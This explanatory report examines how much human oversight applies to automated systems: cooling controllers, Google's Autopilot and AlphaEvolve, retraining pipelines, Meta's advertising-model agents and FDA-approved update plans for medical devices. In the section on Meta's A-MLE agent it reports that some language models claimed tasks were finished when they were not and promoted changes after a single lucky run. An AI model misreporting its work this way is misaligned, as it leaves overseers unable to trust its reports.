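Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the mathematics of a closely related controller. They worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, to adapt the core method used in Google's data centres for two commercial sites. Reinforcement learning means learning which actions work by taking them and measuring the results.

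At each step the controller solves a constrained minimisation. Let *s* be the current sensor readings and *a* a possible set of actions. In slightly simplified notation, the controller looks for

$$\min_a \; \mu_E(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(s,a)$$

subject to

$$x \le a \le y \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_i(s,a) \le u_i \;\text{ for every limit } i.$$

μ_E is the predicted energy use. Several neural networks make each prediction separately, and σ_E measures how much their energy predictions differ. The first constraint keeps each setting between a minimum *x* and a maximum *y*. The second keeps each predicted condition, such as a water temperature, below its limit *u*, after adding a margin for differences between the networks' predictions. α determines how cautious the controller is. For a condition that must stay above a minimum, the signs reverse.

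Suppose the water must stay below 8°C, α is 1, and the networks' disagreement about energy use is the same for all three options. Option A would use 400 kilowatts and give water at 7.0°C, with a disagreement of 0.2°C. B would use 380 kilowatts and give 7.6°C, with a disagreement of 0.6°C. C would use 370 kilowatts and give 8.3°C. The controller chooses A because C would exceed the limit and B might reach 8.2°C. This cautious choice uses 20 kilowatts more than B, which would probably have stayed below the limit.

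The real controller reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings. It samples 100,000 permitted combinations, discards those it predicts will break a limit, and has about a minute to decide. It occasionally picks an option that looks safe but has an uncertain effect on energy use, to learn from the result. It also retrains every day on the data collected so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the controller hands control back to the existing rules when no available action is safe.

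The survey classifies the commercial trials as reinforcement learning but not Google's own data-centre cooling, because it requires a public primary source showing that the data centres use more than predictive control. The classification makes little difference to human supervision, since in both cases software predicts the results of many actions and carries one out without human approval.

The limits were hard to write down because facility managers could recognise a problem when they saw it but had never had to list every possible problem in advance. Luo and colleagues settled on 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. The controller can guarantee that it meets the limits on settings, but it can meet the limits on conditions only if its predictions are right. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that both the AI and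 Trane's conventional controller broke them. The researchers then worked with Trane to correct the limits.

The team also found that a model could predict well and still be useless for control. The old rules had rarely varied the settings, so a network trained on the resulting records could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the load alone. Such a network would have passed a release test that measured only average error. The team therefore also tested whether predictions changed sensibly with the settings, for example when the chiller's target temperature moved by half a degree Fahrenheit.

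### How much energy the controllers saved

Google reported that direct control cut the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later, compared with the data centres' performance before AI control. That comparison cannot fully separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at the sites. The 30% figure is also not directly comparable with the 40% saving reported for the earlier advisory system, which was for total cooling energy in an on-off test at one site. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some savings by restricting the software to a narrower range of operation, which they planned to widen as the technology matured.

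The commercial trials were better controlled. The AI and Trane's rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy than the rules at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, restaurants, homes and a clinic, and it stayed within the limits about as often. Trane's engineers had already tuned the rules for the trial, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the trials did not cover the hottest and coldest seasons, and the AI saved least when the weather was hot and the load was heavy, because the equipment was then running near its maximum and the AI had few choices.

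Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, said in 2018 that "rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Savings in the commercial trials grew, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth came from learning, because engineers had also fixed the software during the trial and the autumn weather made larger savings possible.

### Autopilot sets limits for other people's programs

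Besides the energy lost through inefficient cooling, Google wastes computing capacity when it reserves memory that no program uses. Its internal programs run on clusters, typically of about 10,000 machines, and a scheduler called Borg assigns them to machines. Each job consists of tasks, usually identical copies of a program, and has limits on the memory and processor time each task may use. A task that exceeds its processor limit may slow down, and one that exceeds its memory limit may be killed. To avoid this, engineers who set the limits by hand ask for more than they need. If the email company's engineers expected the spam filter to need 6 gigabytes, they might reserve 12, and no other high-priority job could claim the unused memory.

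*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the Google system that sets these limits automatically. The system can also change the number of tasks, but its effect on memory is easiest to measure. Autopilot forecasts each job's needs from that job's own history, using one of two methods.

The simpler method gives recent use more weight. The weight of a reading halves every 48 hours for memory and every 12 hours for processor use. For jobs that can rarely tolerate a memory failure, Autopilot chooses a limit that covers 98% of this weighted use, with extra weight for heavy loads. For the most sensitive jobs, it uses the recent maximum. It then adds a safety margin of 10 to 15%, or less for large limits. Finally, it applies the highest recommendation from the past hour, so limits rise quickly and fall slowly.

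The other method uses machine learning to compare the costs of different limits. For each possible limit *L*, a model calculates

$$\text{cost}(L) = w_o\,o(L) + w_u\,u(L) + w_\Delta\,\Delta(L).$$

Here *o* counts the readings above the limit, *u* counts the readings below it, and Δ is 1 if the limit would change and 0 if it would stay the same. The weights *w* set the importance of each. Autopilot runs many such models, which differ in how fast they discount old readings and how much margin they add, and uses the one that would have done best on the job's past readings.

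Suppose that of 100 memory readings, 90 were 6 gigabytes, eight were 8 and two were 10. Suppose also that each reading below the limit adds 1 to a penalty, each reading above it adds 10, and changing the limit adds nothing. A limit of 6 then has a penalty of 100, a limit of 8 has 110, and a limit of 10 has 98, so the model picks 10. If each reading above the limit adds only 5, the penalties are 50, 100 and 98, and the model picks 6. The weights therefore matter as much as the forecast. Google's engineers tune them in simulations, and describe them as roughly balancing the money lost through poor service against the money spent on machines.

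Autopilot learns from its choices more easily than the cooling controller does. Once it has recorded how much memory a job used, it can calculate how well every other limit would have worked, except when a low limit killed the task. The cooling controller only has data on the results of the settings it chose.

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs each. Autopilot sets only soft memory limits, which a task may exceed until the machine runs short of memory. Under a hard limit, Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds its allowance.

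| Who set the memory limit | Average share of the limit left unused | Days on which a job had no memory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Job owner, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% |
| Job owner, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% |
| Autopilot, weighted history | 31% | Over 99.5% |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | Over 99.5% |

Jobs under Autopilot therefore had less unused memory and fewer days with failures. But the researchers did not assign jobs to the groups at random, and owners may have kept manual limits for jobs that are hard to predict. Their comparison of 500 jobs before and after moving to Autopilot is more convincing. Average unused memory fell from 75% to 20%, and total waste fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. The number of days on which a job had a memory failure fell from 348 in the month before the move to 48 in the month after. The comparison included only jobs that had moved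 successfully, though the researchers say that most do.

Setting limits for one job can affect others. If Autopilot raises a limit and the task no longer fits on its machine, Borg may evict a less important task, which then needs space elsewhere and may displace another. This resembles the interfering loops that Kephart and Chess described. Google had already reduced the number of priority levels to make such chains of evictions less common, and Autopilot's calculation includes a penalty for each change.

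Autopilot can also hide faults. In one incident, a new version of a program with a manual limit kept using more memory because of a bug. Alarms began at about 17:30, but an engineer didn't raise the limit until 19:30. Rzadca and colleagues argue that Autopilot would have raised it automatically and given engineers more time to find the bug. That seems right for the users, but the failures also drew attention to the bug. Most Google engineers who set limits manually preferred hard limits, which reveal such leaks sooner.

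Google delegated these decisions gradually. New forecasting methods ran first in simulation, then alongside the live system without acting on it, then for a small fraction of users. Google deployed successful methods one cluster at a time, several hours apart, and engineers could roll them back. At first, job owners had to opt in. Google later turned Autopilot on by default for new jobs and small existing ones, told owners in advance and let them opt out. By 2020, jobs managed by Autopilot accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's machines. Owners can set upper and lower bounds on its choices or supply their own forecasting method, and quotas cap the total resources a user's jobs can reserve in a cluster.

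### A scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve

Even with accurate limits, Borg can waste capacity by putting jobs on the wrong machines. If a machine has 20 idle processors but no memory left, new jobs cannot use those processors. Google used AlphaEvolve to write a better rule for placing jobs.

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Google's language model, Gemini, then proposes changes to the program. The evaluator runs each new version, and the better ones go into a database that the model draws on for further proposals. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues mark which parts of the program the model may rewrite. The model can also help rewrite its own instructions. Users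 may let a language model judge qualities such as simplicity, but people provide the main scoring code.

For the scheduling problem, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that used past workloads. The search produced a rule short enough to print here. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

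$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 5 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. The rule prefers the first machine. On the second, the job would leave one processor and 48 gigabytes, and few later jobs could use all that memory with so little processing power.

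The rule outperformed the existing one on recent workloads that were not used in the search, so Google introduced it everywhere. On average, it recovers otherwise idle capacity equal to 0.7% of the company's computing resources, or 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gave the same figure and added that the rule had been in production for over a year.

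Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have scored the machines directly. Novikov and colleagues preferred code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer who reads the formula can see that its last two terms favour machines where the job would take equal shares of memory and processing. She can also see that the formula would divide by zero for a job with a processor request of zero, and check whether such jobs exist. A neural network might have a similar flaw, but she would have to find it by testing. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine too small for it.

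Google tailored the rule to its own workloads, and the formula does not retrain. An engineer can read the rule but can't tell from that whether it will suit next year's jobs. If the mix of jobs changes, someone has to notice that the benefit is falling and run a new search.

### Speeding up Gemini's own training

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Training involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip does by splitting them into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the block sizes using half of a collection of real examples, and the other half was used for testing. The program that does these multiplications ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the program accounted for about a twentieth of the training time.

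The larger saving may be engineers' time, because a search that took days replaced several months of work. Novikov and colleagues described the gains to AlphaEvolve itself as moderate and said each round of improvement took months. In this case a model makes training its successors cheaper, but people still choose the problem, write the evaluator and put the result to use.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve had found better rules for what to keep in fast temporary storage, work that had previously taken people months of intensive effort. It had also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage for each request. Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest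 problems* (July 2026) announced that all Google Cloud customers could use it. Google has not published a newer figure for the scheduling rule, and Google Cloud's announcement repeats the 0.7%.

### Continuous control, limits and written rules

The cooling controller acts continuously, Autopilot sets limits for users' computing jobs, and AlphaEvolve writes a rule that people then adopt. These differences affect the answers to the five questions.

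| Question | Cooling controller | Autopilot | AlphaEvolve and its scheduling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and limits? | Engineers choose the energy goal; operators define the safety limits | Engineers weigh waste against failures; owners can set bounds | Engineers write the evaluator; Borg decides which machines qualify |
| What starts an action? | A five-minute clock | A new job, or a change in its measured use | An engineer starts the search; each new job then triggers the rule |
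| Who approves it? | Two layers of software checks | The owner, by opting in or not opting out; nobody approves each limit | Engineers approve the rule; nobody approves each placement |
| Can the system change its goal, tests or powers? | Not in the published design, although it retrains its predictions | It can switch forecasting models but not change the cost weights | It can rewrite marked code and some instructions, but not the main scoring code |
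| Can a person stop and reverse it in time? | Operators can return to the old rules, but excess heat takes time to remove | Owners can opt out, but a killed task may already have delayed users | Engineers can restore the old rule, but capacity already wasted is gone |

If Google disconnected the AI model behind each system, the cooling plant would return to its old rules and probably use more energy. Autopilot's limits would stay where they were and gradually stop fitting the jobs. The scheduler would run as before, because AlphaEvolve finished writing the scheduling rule before it took effect. Engineers can therefore take as long as they like to review such a rule, but they can't do that with cooling actions, which come every five minutes.

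A written scheduling rule is in one way riskier than a cooling setting, because a poor rule affects every data centre that adopts it until someone notices, while a poor cooling setting affects one data centre and may last only five minutes. Even after review, the code should therefore be introduced gradually, as Google does with new versions of Autopilot. Faster searches are also likely to create pressure to shorten the review, because a week of checking that adds little to a six-month project more than quadruples the length of a two-day one.

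None of the three systems decides whose work deserves the computing power. Autopilot can lower a job's memory limit when the job isn't using the memory, but it cannot judge that a team's project is unimportant and cut the team's quota. Dividing computing power between research aims at an AI company would require judging how important each aim is, which can't be done from records of past memory use.

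## Models retrained automatically on new data

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule stays the same until an engineer starts a new search. Many of Google's other models, including ones that recommend videos and apps, retrain automatically on new data at least daily. Retraining carries a risk that adding a database index does not, because the model in use affects the data that the next one learns from.

### Installing a pipeline instead of a model

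Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning systems, describes three levels of automation. At level 0, data scientists build a model by hand and pass it to engineers, who install it. They do this only a couple of times a year, and nobody tracks the model's predictions afterwards. At level 1, the team installs the whole training pipeline, which then keeps producing and releasing models. At level 2, software also builds, tests and installs new versions of the pipeline's own code, although data scientists still write it.

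A level 1 pipeline can start on request, on a schedule, when new data arrive, when the model's performance falls, or when the data drift. Measuring performance requires the right answers, which may come late: a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Detecting drift requires only the incoming data. If the share of messages in Portuguese rises from 2% to 9% in a week, software can detect the change before anyone knows how many of those messages the spam filter got wrong.

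But apparent drift may also come from broken data. Google Cloud advises stopping the pipeline so that people can investigate if the data have an unexpected structure or values. It advises retraining the model if the data's statistical properties have changed significantly. Suppose a shop's payment provider starts sending amounts in euros instead of cents. Every amount is still a number, but the average falls by a factor of 100. Unless someone has specified a plausible range for amounts, the pipeline may treat the error as drift and retrain the model on the incorrect amounts.

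### Data checks, release tests and rollback

*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes the platform that Google's product teams use to build such pipelines. Each team keeps a schema, which lists the features the data should contain, their types and their permitted values. When new data don't match, the software reports the anomaly and suggests a change to the schema that would accept it. An engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong, because the software would never block any data if it accepted its own suggestions.

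The release test then checks whether the new model loads without crashing and stays within limits on memory and processing power. It also compares the model's accuracy with a fixed threshold and with that of the model in use. If the new model fails, the old one stays in place and the pipeline alerts the team.

The fixed threshold guards against slow decline. Suppose a team accepts a new spam filter if its catch rate is no more than half a percentage point below the previous filter's, since results vary a little from day to day. After six releases, the catch rate could fall from 98% to 95% without any filter failing the comparison with the one before. A fixed minimum of 95% would reject a seventh filter if the rate fell again. Google Cloud also recommends checking results for separate groups, such as customers in each region, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

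A model that passes can go live in stages. In a canary release, it first handles a small share of the traffic. A faulty filter that misfiles 2% of wanted mail would misfile 120,000 of the email company's six million wanted messages in a day if it handled all the traffic, but only 1,200 if it handled 1%. An A/B test also compares results for users of the old and new models.

The pipeline records where the previous model is stored so that engineers can roll back to it. However, restoring that model doesn't remove the data collected while the faulty one was running, so the next model may be trained on the faulty model's errors. Some pipelines use "warm-starting", in which a new model begins with some of the old one's learned values. Engineers who roll back such a pipeline need to check which model those values came from.

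All these checks need thresholds, and Baylor and colleagues found them hard to set. If the thresholds are too strict, users tire of the alerts and ignore them. Loose thresholds caught most of the bugs that Google's teams knew about, because those bugs changed the results dramatically. The researchers acknowledged that they may never have noticed subtler faults.

### Most of the models Google trained never went live

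*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao et al., 2021) studied 3,000 TFX pipelines at Google over about four months. The pipelines trained 450,000 models for uses such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. Most pipelines trained about one model a day, but the average was seven, and 1.12% updated their models more than 100 times a day.

Most of these models never reached users. The study gives the released share as one in four in one place and about one in five in another, so roughly 340,000 to 360,000 models went unreleased. Failing a release test was not the only possible reason. Some pipelines train several models side by side as experiments, and others limit how often a new model can go live. The researchers found no simple cause. The data and the training code had changed about as much before released models as before unreleased ones.

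Only about half of the pipelines used TFX's data and model checks, which can block a release. Some of the others may have had their own checks. Every pipeline in the study had released at least one model, so these weren't just experiments.

Xin and colleagues also trained a model to predict, before each training run began, whether the resulting model would be released. On past data, cancelling the runs predicted to fail would have saved half of the wasted computing power without losing any released models. With this predictor in use, software would also decide which models to train. The predictor's mistakes would be harder to correct, because a cancelled run produces no model to evaluate, so a predictor retrained on the completed runs can't learn which cancellations were wrong.

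### When a model chooses its own evidence

Police software can have the same problem when it uses records of past crimes to decide where to send officers, who then add the crimes they find to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn, for a town with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each ball in the urn stands for a crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour. The goal is to divide the officer's days in proportion to the crime in each area.

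Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance on each visit to B. B should get 11 days in every 21, or 52%. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the first ball the software adds has a 52% chance of being black, which matches the goal. But once 60% of the balls are black, the officer finds a crime in A on 4% of days (0.4 × 0.10) and in B on 6.6% of days (0.6 × 0.11), so 62% of new balls are black. When 90% of the balls are black, 91% of new ones are. The proportion of black balls is always higher among the new balls than among those already in the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100%.

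The proof concerns the long run, and B's share can rise very slowly when the two rates are this close. Ignoring chance, it would take about 1,400 discovered crimes, or roughly 37 years of one officer's work, for B's share to rise from 50% to 60%. If B's rate were 20%, its share would reach 90% after about 880 discovered crimes, although the correct share would be 67%.

Luck can matter more than the difference in crime rates. If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. The officer then has a one in five chance of ending up spending more than 90% of days in either area.

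Residents' reports reduce the problem, because they come from both areas wherever the officer is. Suppose residents report crimes at the same rates of 10% and 11%. If reports and the officer's discoveries count equally, the urn formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. If reports have only 5% of the weight, B gets 71%. The problem is therefore worst for crimes that residents seldom report. Ensign and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, in which Lum and Isaac found that the commercial program PredPol repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods.

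Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the inputs can fix the loop without changing the prediction software. Crime counts alone don't show how often the officer visited each area. Ten crimes in 100 visits and 50 crimes in 500 visits are both a rate of 10%, but someone who sees only the counts would think the second area had five times as much crime.

### When repeated retraining settles down

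Some feedback loops settle down as the model is retrained. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they predict. One of its examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 6% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and the extra interest charged for each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate. If the bank predicts 6%, then 8.4% default. After retraining, it predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. The next two rounds give default rates of 9.7% and 9.9%, and the prediction eventually settles at 10%.

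If each predicted point instead caused 1.2 points of defaults, the figures would go from 6% to 13%, 22% and 32%, and keep rising. The difference is that in the first case the data change by less than the prediction did, so each correction is smaller than the last. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, gives the general condition for repeated retraining to settle:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

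ε is the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ and β describe the slope of the model's error, which training follows to find the best settings. γ is the least this slope changes when the settings move by one unit, so a high γ means the error has a sharp minimum. β is the most the slope can change when the settings or the data move by one unit. If the bank measures error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome, γ and β are equal, and the condition is that ε must be below 1. A value of 0.4 meets it and 1.2 does not.

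The guarantee has limited use in practice because it requires an error with a single, well-defined minimum. Deep neural networks generally lack one, and about two-thirds of the training runs in Xin and colleagues' study used such networks. Retraining them may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The model that retraining settles on isn't necessarily good. At 10%, the bank's predictions are accurate, but its own interest rates cause four in ten of the defaults. Retraining can't reveal this, because it compares predictions only with what happened under those rates. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the model retraining settles on can even have the highest error of any available model, when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. The proof uses a specially constructed case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

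### A release test with the same blind spot

A release test may not protect against these loops, because it often uses data from the same source as the training. Suppose the spam filter handles six million wanted messages in a day and misfiles 1% of them, or 60,000. Customers find 3,000 of these in their spam folders and click "not spam". The pipeline records the other 57,000 as spam.

The next night, one candidate filter repeats all these mistakes. According to the records, it has misfiled only 3,000 messages, or 0.05% of wanted mail, so it passes the 0.1% limit. Another candidate correctly delivers all 60,000, but 57,000 of those are recorded as spam, so it appears to catch 1.4 percentage points less spam than the first. The test therefore favours the worse filter. A stricter limit would not help, because the error is in the records used to score the candidates.

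Baylor and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the training data accidentally include the answer. A spam data set might have a column showing whether a customer later moved the message to the spam folder. A filter that relies on this column scores very well on stored messages, but the column doesn't help it classify a new message, which no customer has moved yet. The release test can't detect the fault if its data contain the same column.

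The remedy is to collect data that the model did not select. The email company could ask people to read 1,000 messages chosen at random from the spam folder. If the folder holds about four million spam messages and the 60,000 wanted messages misfiled there, the readers should find about 15 wanted messages, enough to show that the recorded error rate of 0.05% is far too low. Police could likewise send an officer to areas chosen at random on some days. Either remedy takes staff time or leads to some worse decisions today in exchange for better data, so a pipeline that optimises only today's score would not use it.

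### Old models and human oversights

Stopping automatic retraining would avoid the feedback from one model to the next but would leave old models in use. *Continuous Training for Production ML in the TensorFlow Extended (TFX) Platform*, a Google paper on running such pipelines, warns that interruptions make models stale and degrade the services that depend on them. Google Play, the company's app store, gets thousands of new apps every day. A model can't learn to recommend apps that are missing from its training data, so delaying retraining by a month for human review could keep users from finding a good new app during that time.

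Google Play's model learns from hundreds of billions of examples, and training it from scratch can take several days. Google Play therefore uses warm-starting to release good models more often, which makes each model depend more on its predecessors.

Automatic checks also find errors that people have missed. At Google Play, a comparison of live records with training data from the same day found several features that were always present in training but always missing from the live records. The model had learned to use information it never received in practice. In an A/B test, fixing this increased app installations from the store's main page by 2%. The release test has also prevented system failures from sending half-trained models to users.

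Baylor and colleagues report that no product team requested the release test when Google first built it. Few teams turned it on after hearing what it did, because they saw extra overhead and a risk of being left with an old model. They became eager to use it only after a fault that it would have caught, so the researchers planned to turn it on by default. In this case, the default probably protects users better than leaving the choice to each team.

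### Meta's agent for improving advertising models

A TFX pipeline retrains a model on new data but doesn't change the model's design. Someone still has to think of a better design, write the code and test it. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an AI agent that now does much of this work for the models that choose which advertisements people see.

An engineer first works out a plan with the agent, REA. REA draws ideas from a database of past experiments and from a component that analyzes the current model and recent research, and it estimates how much computing power the plan will need. Once the engineer confirms the plan, REA tests the ideas separately, combines the promising ones and uses the rest of the computing budget on the best combinations.

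A training job can take days, so REA starts it, shuts down and resumes when the result is ready. If a job fails, REA checks a list of common faults and can debug the problem, drop the experiment or change the plan within set limits. It records each result in the database and can use those results for later ideas.

Engineers still approve the plan, the computing budget and the agent's access, but nobody approves each experiment or repair. People make the final decision on what to launch. REA can work only on the code for Meta's ad-ranking models, and it pauses or stops runs that reach the budget limit. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), REA can also use a system that writes low-level code for the company's chips, so it can work on the models' speed as well as their design.

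Meta reports that REA "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" across six models. The claim is hard to interpret because Meta defines neither the baseline nor the measure of accuracy. A mature advertising model is unlikely to become twice as accurate in the ordinary sense, so the figure may mean that REA's improvements were twice as large as those from earlier methods. The staffing figure is clearer, with three engineers producing proposals for eight models, work that would previously have taken 16 engineers. This figure counts all proposals, whether or not Meta went on to launch them.

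*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Meta agent in more detail. The agent's best set of changes reduced one experimental model's prediction error by 2.56% in tests on stored data. Engineers can approve, change or stop the work after each stage, including the choice of ideas, the plan, the results and the final proposal. The researchers say that the agent's proposals passed human review much more often than those from earlier methods, but give no figures.

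The agent sometimes called functions that did not exist, mistook equipment faults for bad ideas, or promoted a change after a single lucky run. Some of the weaker language models tested reported tasks as finished when they were not. Changing only the language model also changed how the agent behaved. Under prompts designed to create competitive pressure, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement in the comparison, while OpenAI's GPT-5 became more cautious. A company that switches to a newer language model should therefore retest the whole agent, even if the agent's instructions and permissions stay the same.

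When experiments are easy to run, a useless change is also more likely to pass a release test by luck. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. Gao and colleagues' agent reduces this risk by automatically repeating runs whose results vary too much. A fresh test on live users would help more, partly because stored advertising data have the same weakness as the police records, since people can click only on advertisements that the current model selected for them.

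### The pipeline and the agent compared

| Question | Fixed retraining pipeline | Meta's REA |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and limits? | Engineers write the training code, the schema and the release thresholds | Engineers set the access and computing budget, and agree a plan with the agent |
| What starts an action? | A clock, new data, worse performance or drift | An engineer starts a project; the agent's plan and each result then determine the next step |
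| Who approves it? | The release test, if the team uses one | Engineers approve the plan and the launch; nobody approves each experiment |
| Can the system change its own goal, tests or powers? | It can replace the model but not its own code or thresholds | It can change model code and add to the records it learns from; engineers control its access and budget |
| Can a person stop and reverse it in time? | Rollback is quick, but the data a bad model produced remain | Engineers can reject a change before users see it, but cannot recover the computing power |

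REA makes more kinds of decision than the pipeline but has less freedom to affect the public. A pipeline can release a new model to millions of users under approval that engineers gave months earlier, much as a regulator can approve a plan for future updates to a medical device. REA can redesign a model, but a person decides whether to release it. An organisation could remove this difference by connecting the agent's output to an automatic release test, which might require only a small software change.

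REA's work also does not directly improve REA. A better advertising model helps sell more advertising, but it doesn't change the language model that REA runs on. Agents that help train language models can directly improve the kind of model they run on.

Faster experiments give engineers more proposals to approve. Meta says early users went from one proposal to five in the same period. An engineer who spent weeks on a single experiment would have known which runs failed and which results looked odd. With five proposals to judge, she has less time for each and relies on the agent's write-up for much of what she knows about them.

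## Medical devices that may update within a plan approved in advance

Google's product teams can release a retrained model without outside approval, but a medical device manufacturer often needs a regulator's permission, because a worse model could miss a tumour or fail to sound an alarm. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers get that permission in advance for some changes, including retraining.

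### A fixed approval for a changing model

Manufacturers generally need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer usually has to apply again before making a significant change.

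Reviewing each new version before release works better for an artificial hip than for a model that could improve whenever new data arrive. Suppose a manufacturer retrains its model every month and each review takes five months. It would have five versions under review at once, and hospitals would always be using a version at least five months old.

Manufacturers have mostly sold "locked" models, which do not change after authorisation. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that all the AI devices then on the market were locked. Locking a model prevents bad updates, but the model can still drift, becoming less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients.

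In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed a "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP), and Congress later added the idea to the U.S. Code. A manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. By law, a manufacturer using this route must compare its product with the older device as the FDA authorised it, without any changes later made under a plan. Otherwise the FDA could clear a device for resembling a version it had never examined.

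FDA official Jessica Paulsen told manufacturers in the agency's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional and that the law covers every type of device. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for devices in general. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

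### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. It keeps the three parts that the December 2024 version describes in detail.

The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind, extend it to images from another make of scanner, or improve its performance on patients who were rare in the original data. Each change must keep the device within its intended use. "We will improve the model" would be too vague, because the FDA could not tell which tests the improved model should pass.

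The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four kinds of work:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the model that may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or measured drift.
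- **Testing.** The manufacturer chooses the measures, statistical tests and pass marks before it has a new model to test.
- **Release.** The manufacturer explains how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original can reveal a slow decline over many updates, as the fixed minimum did for the spam filter.

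The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together. For example, one update might make a monitor ignore small dips in blood oxygen, to reduce false alarms. Another might let it work with a sensor that averages readings over a longer time, which makes real dips look smaller. Each change could be safe alone, but together they might hide a dangerous fall in oxygen.

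### Retraining an intensive-care alarm

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

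The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin allows a drop of two percentage points, so the new version must detect at least 88%. In a test on 4,000 emergencies, it detects 89.5% and gives far fewer false alarms. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the true figure is very probably above 88%. The new version therefore passes, and the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, records the change in its own files and releases the update without asking the FDA.

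In another version of the example, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the model can now predict that a patient will become unstable. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. This illustrates the distinction Zheng and colleagues drew between capability and permission. The new ability might save lives, but nobody has yet checked how often the predictions are wrong or what doctors would do in response.

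Now suppose the retrained model halves the number of false alarms but detects only 86% of emergencies. The protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and leaving hospitals with their current version. But if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a faulty cable that corrupted the test signals, the manufacturer may fix the problem and test again. This exception is sensible, but the manufacturer does the investigating, and one that found an excuse after every failure could keep testing until a bad model passed by luck.

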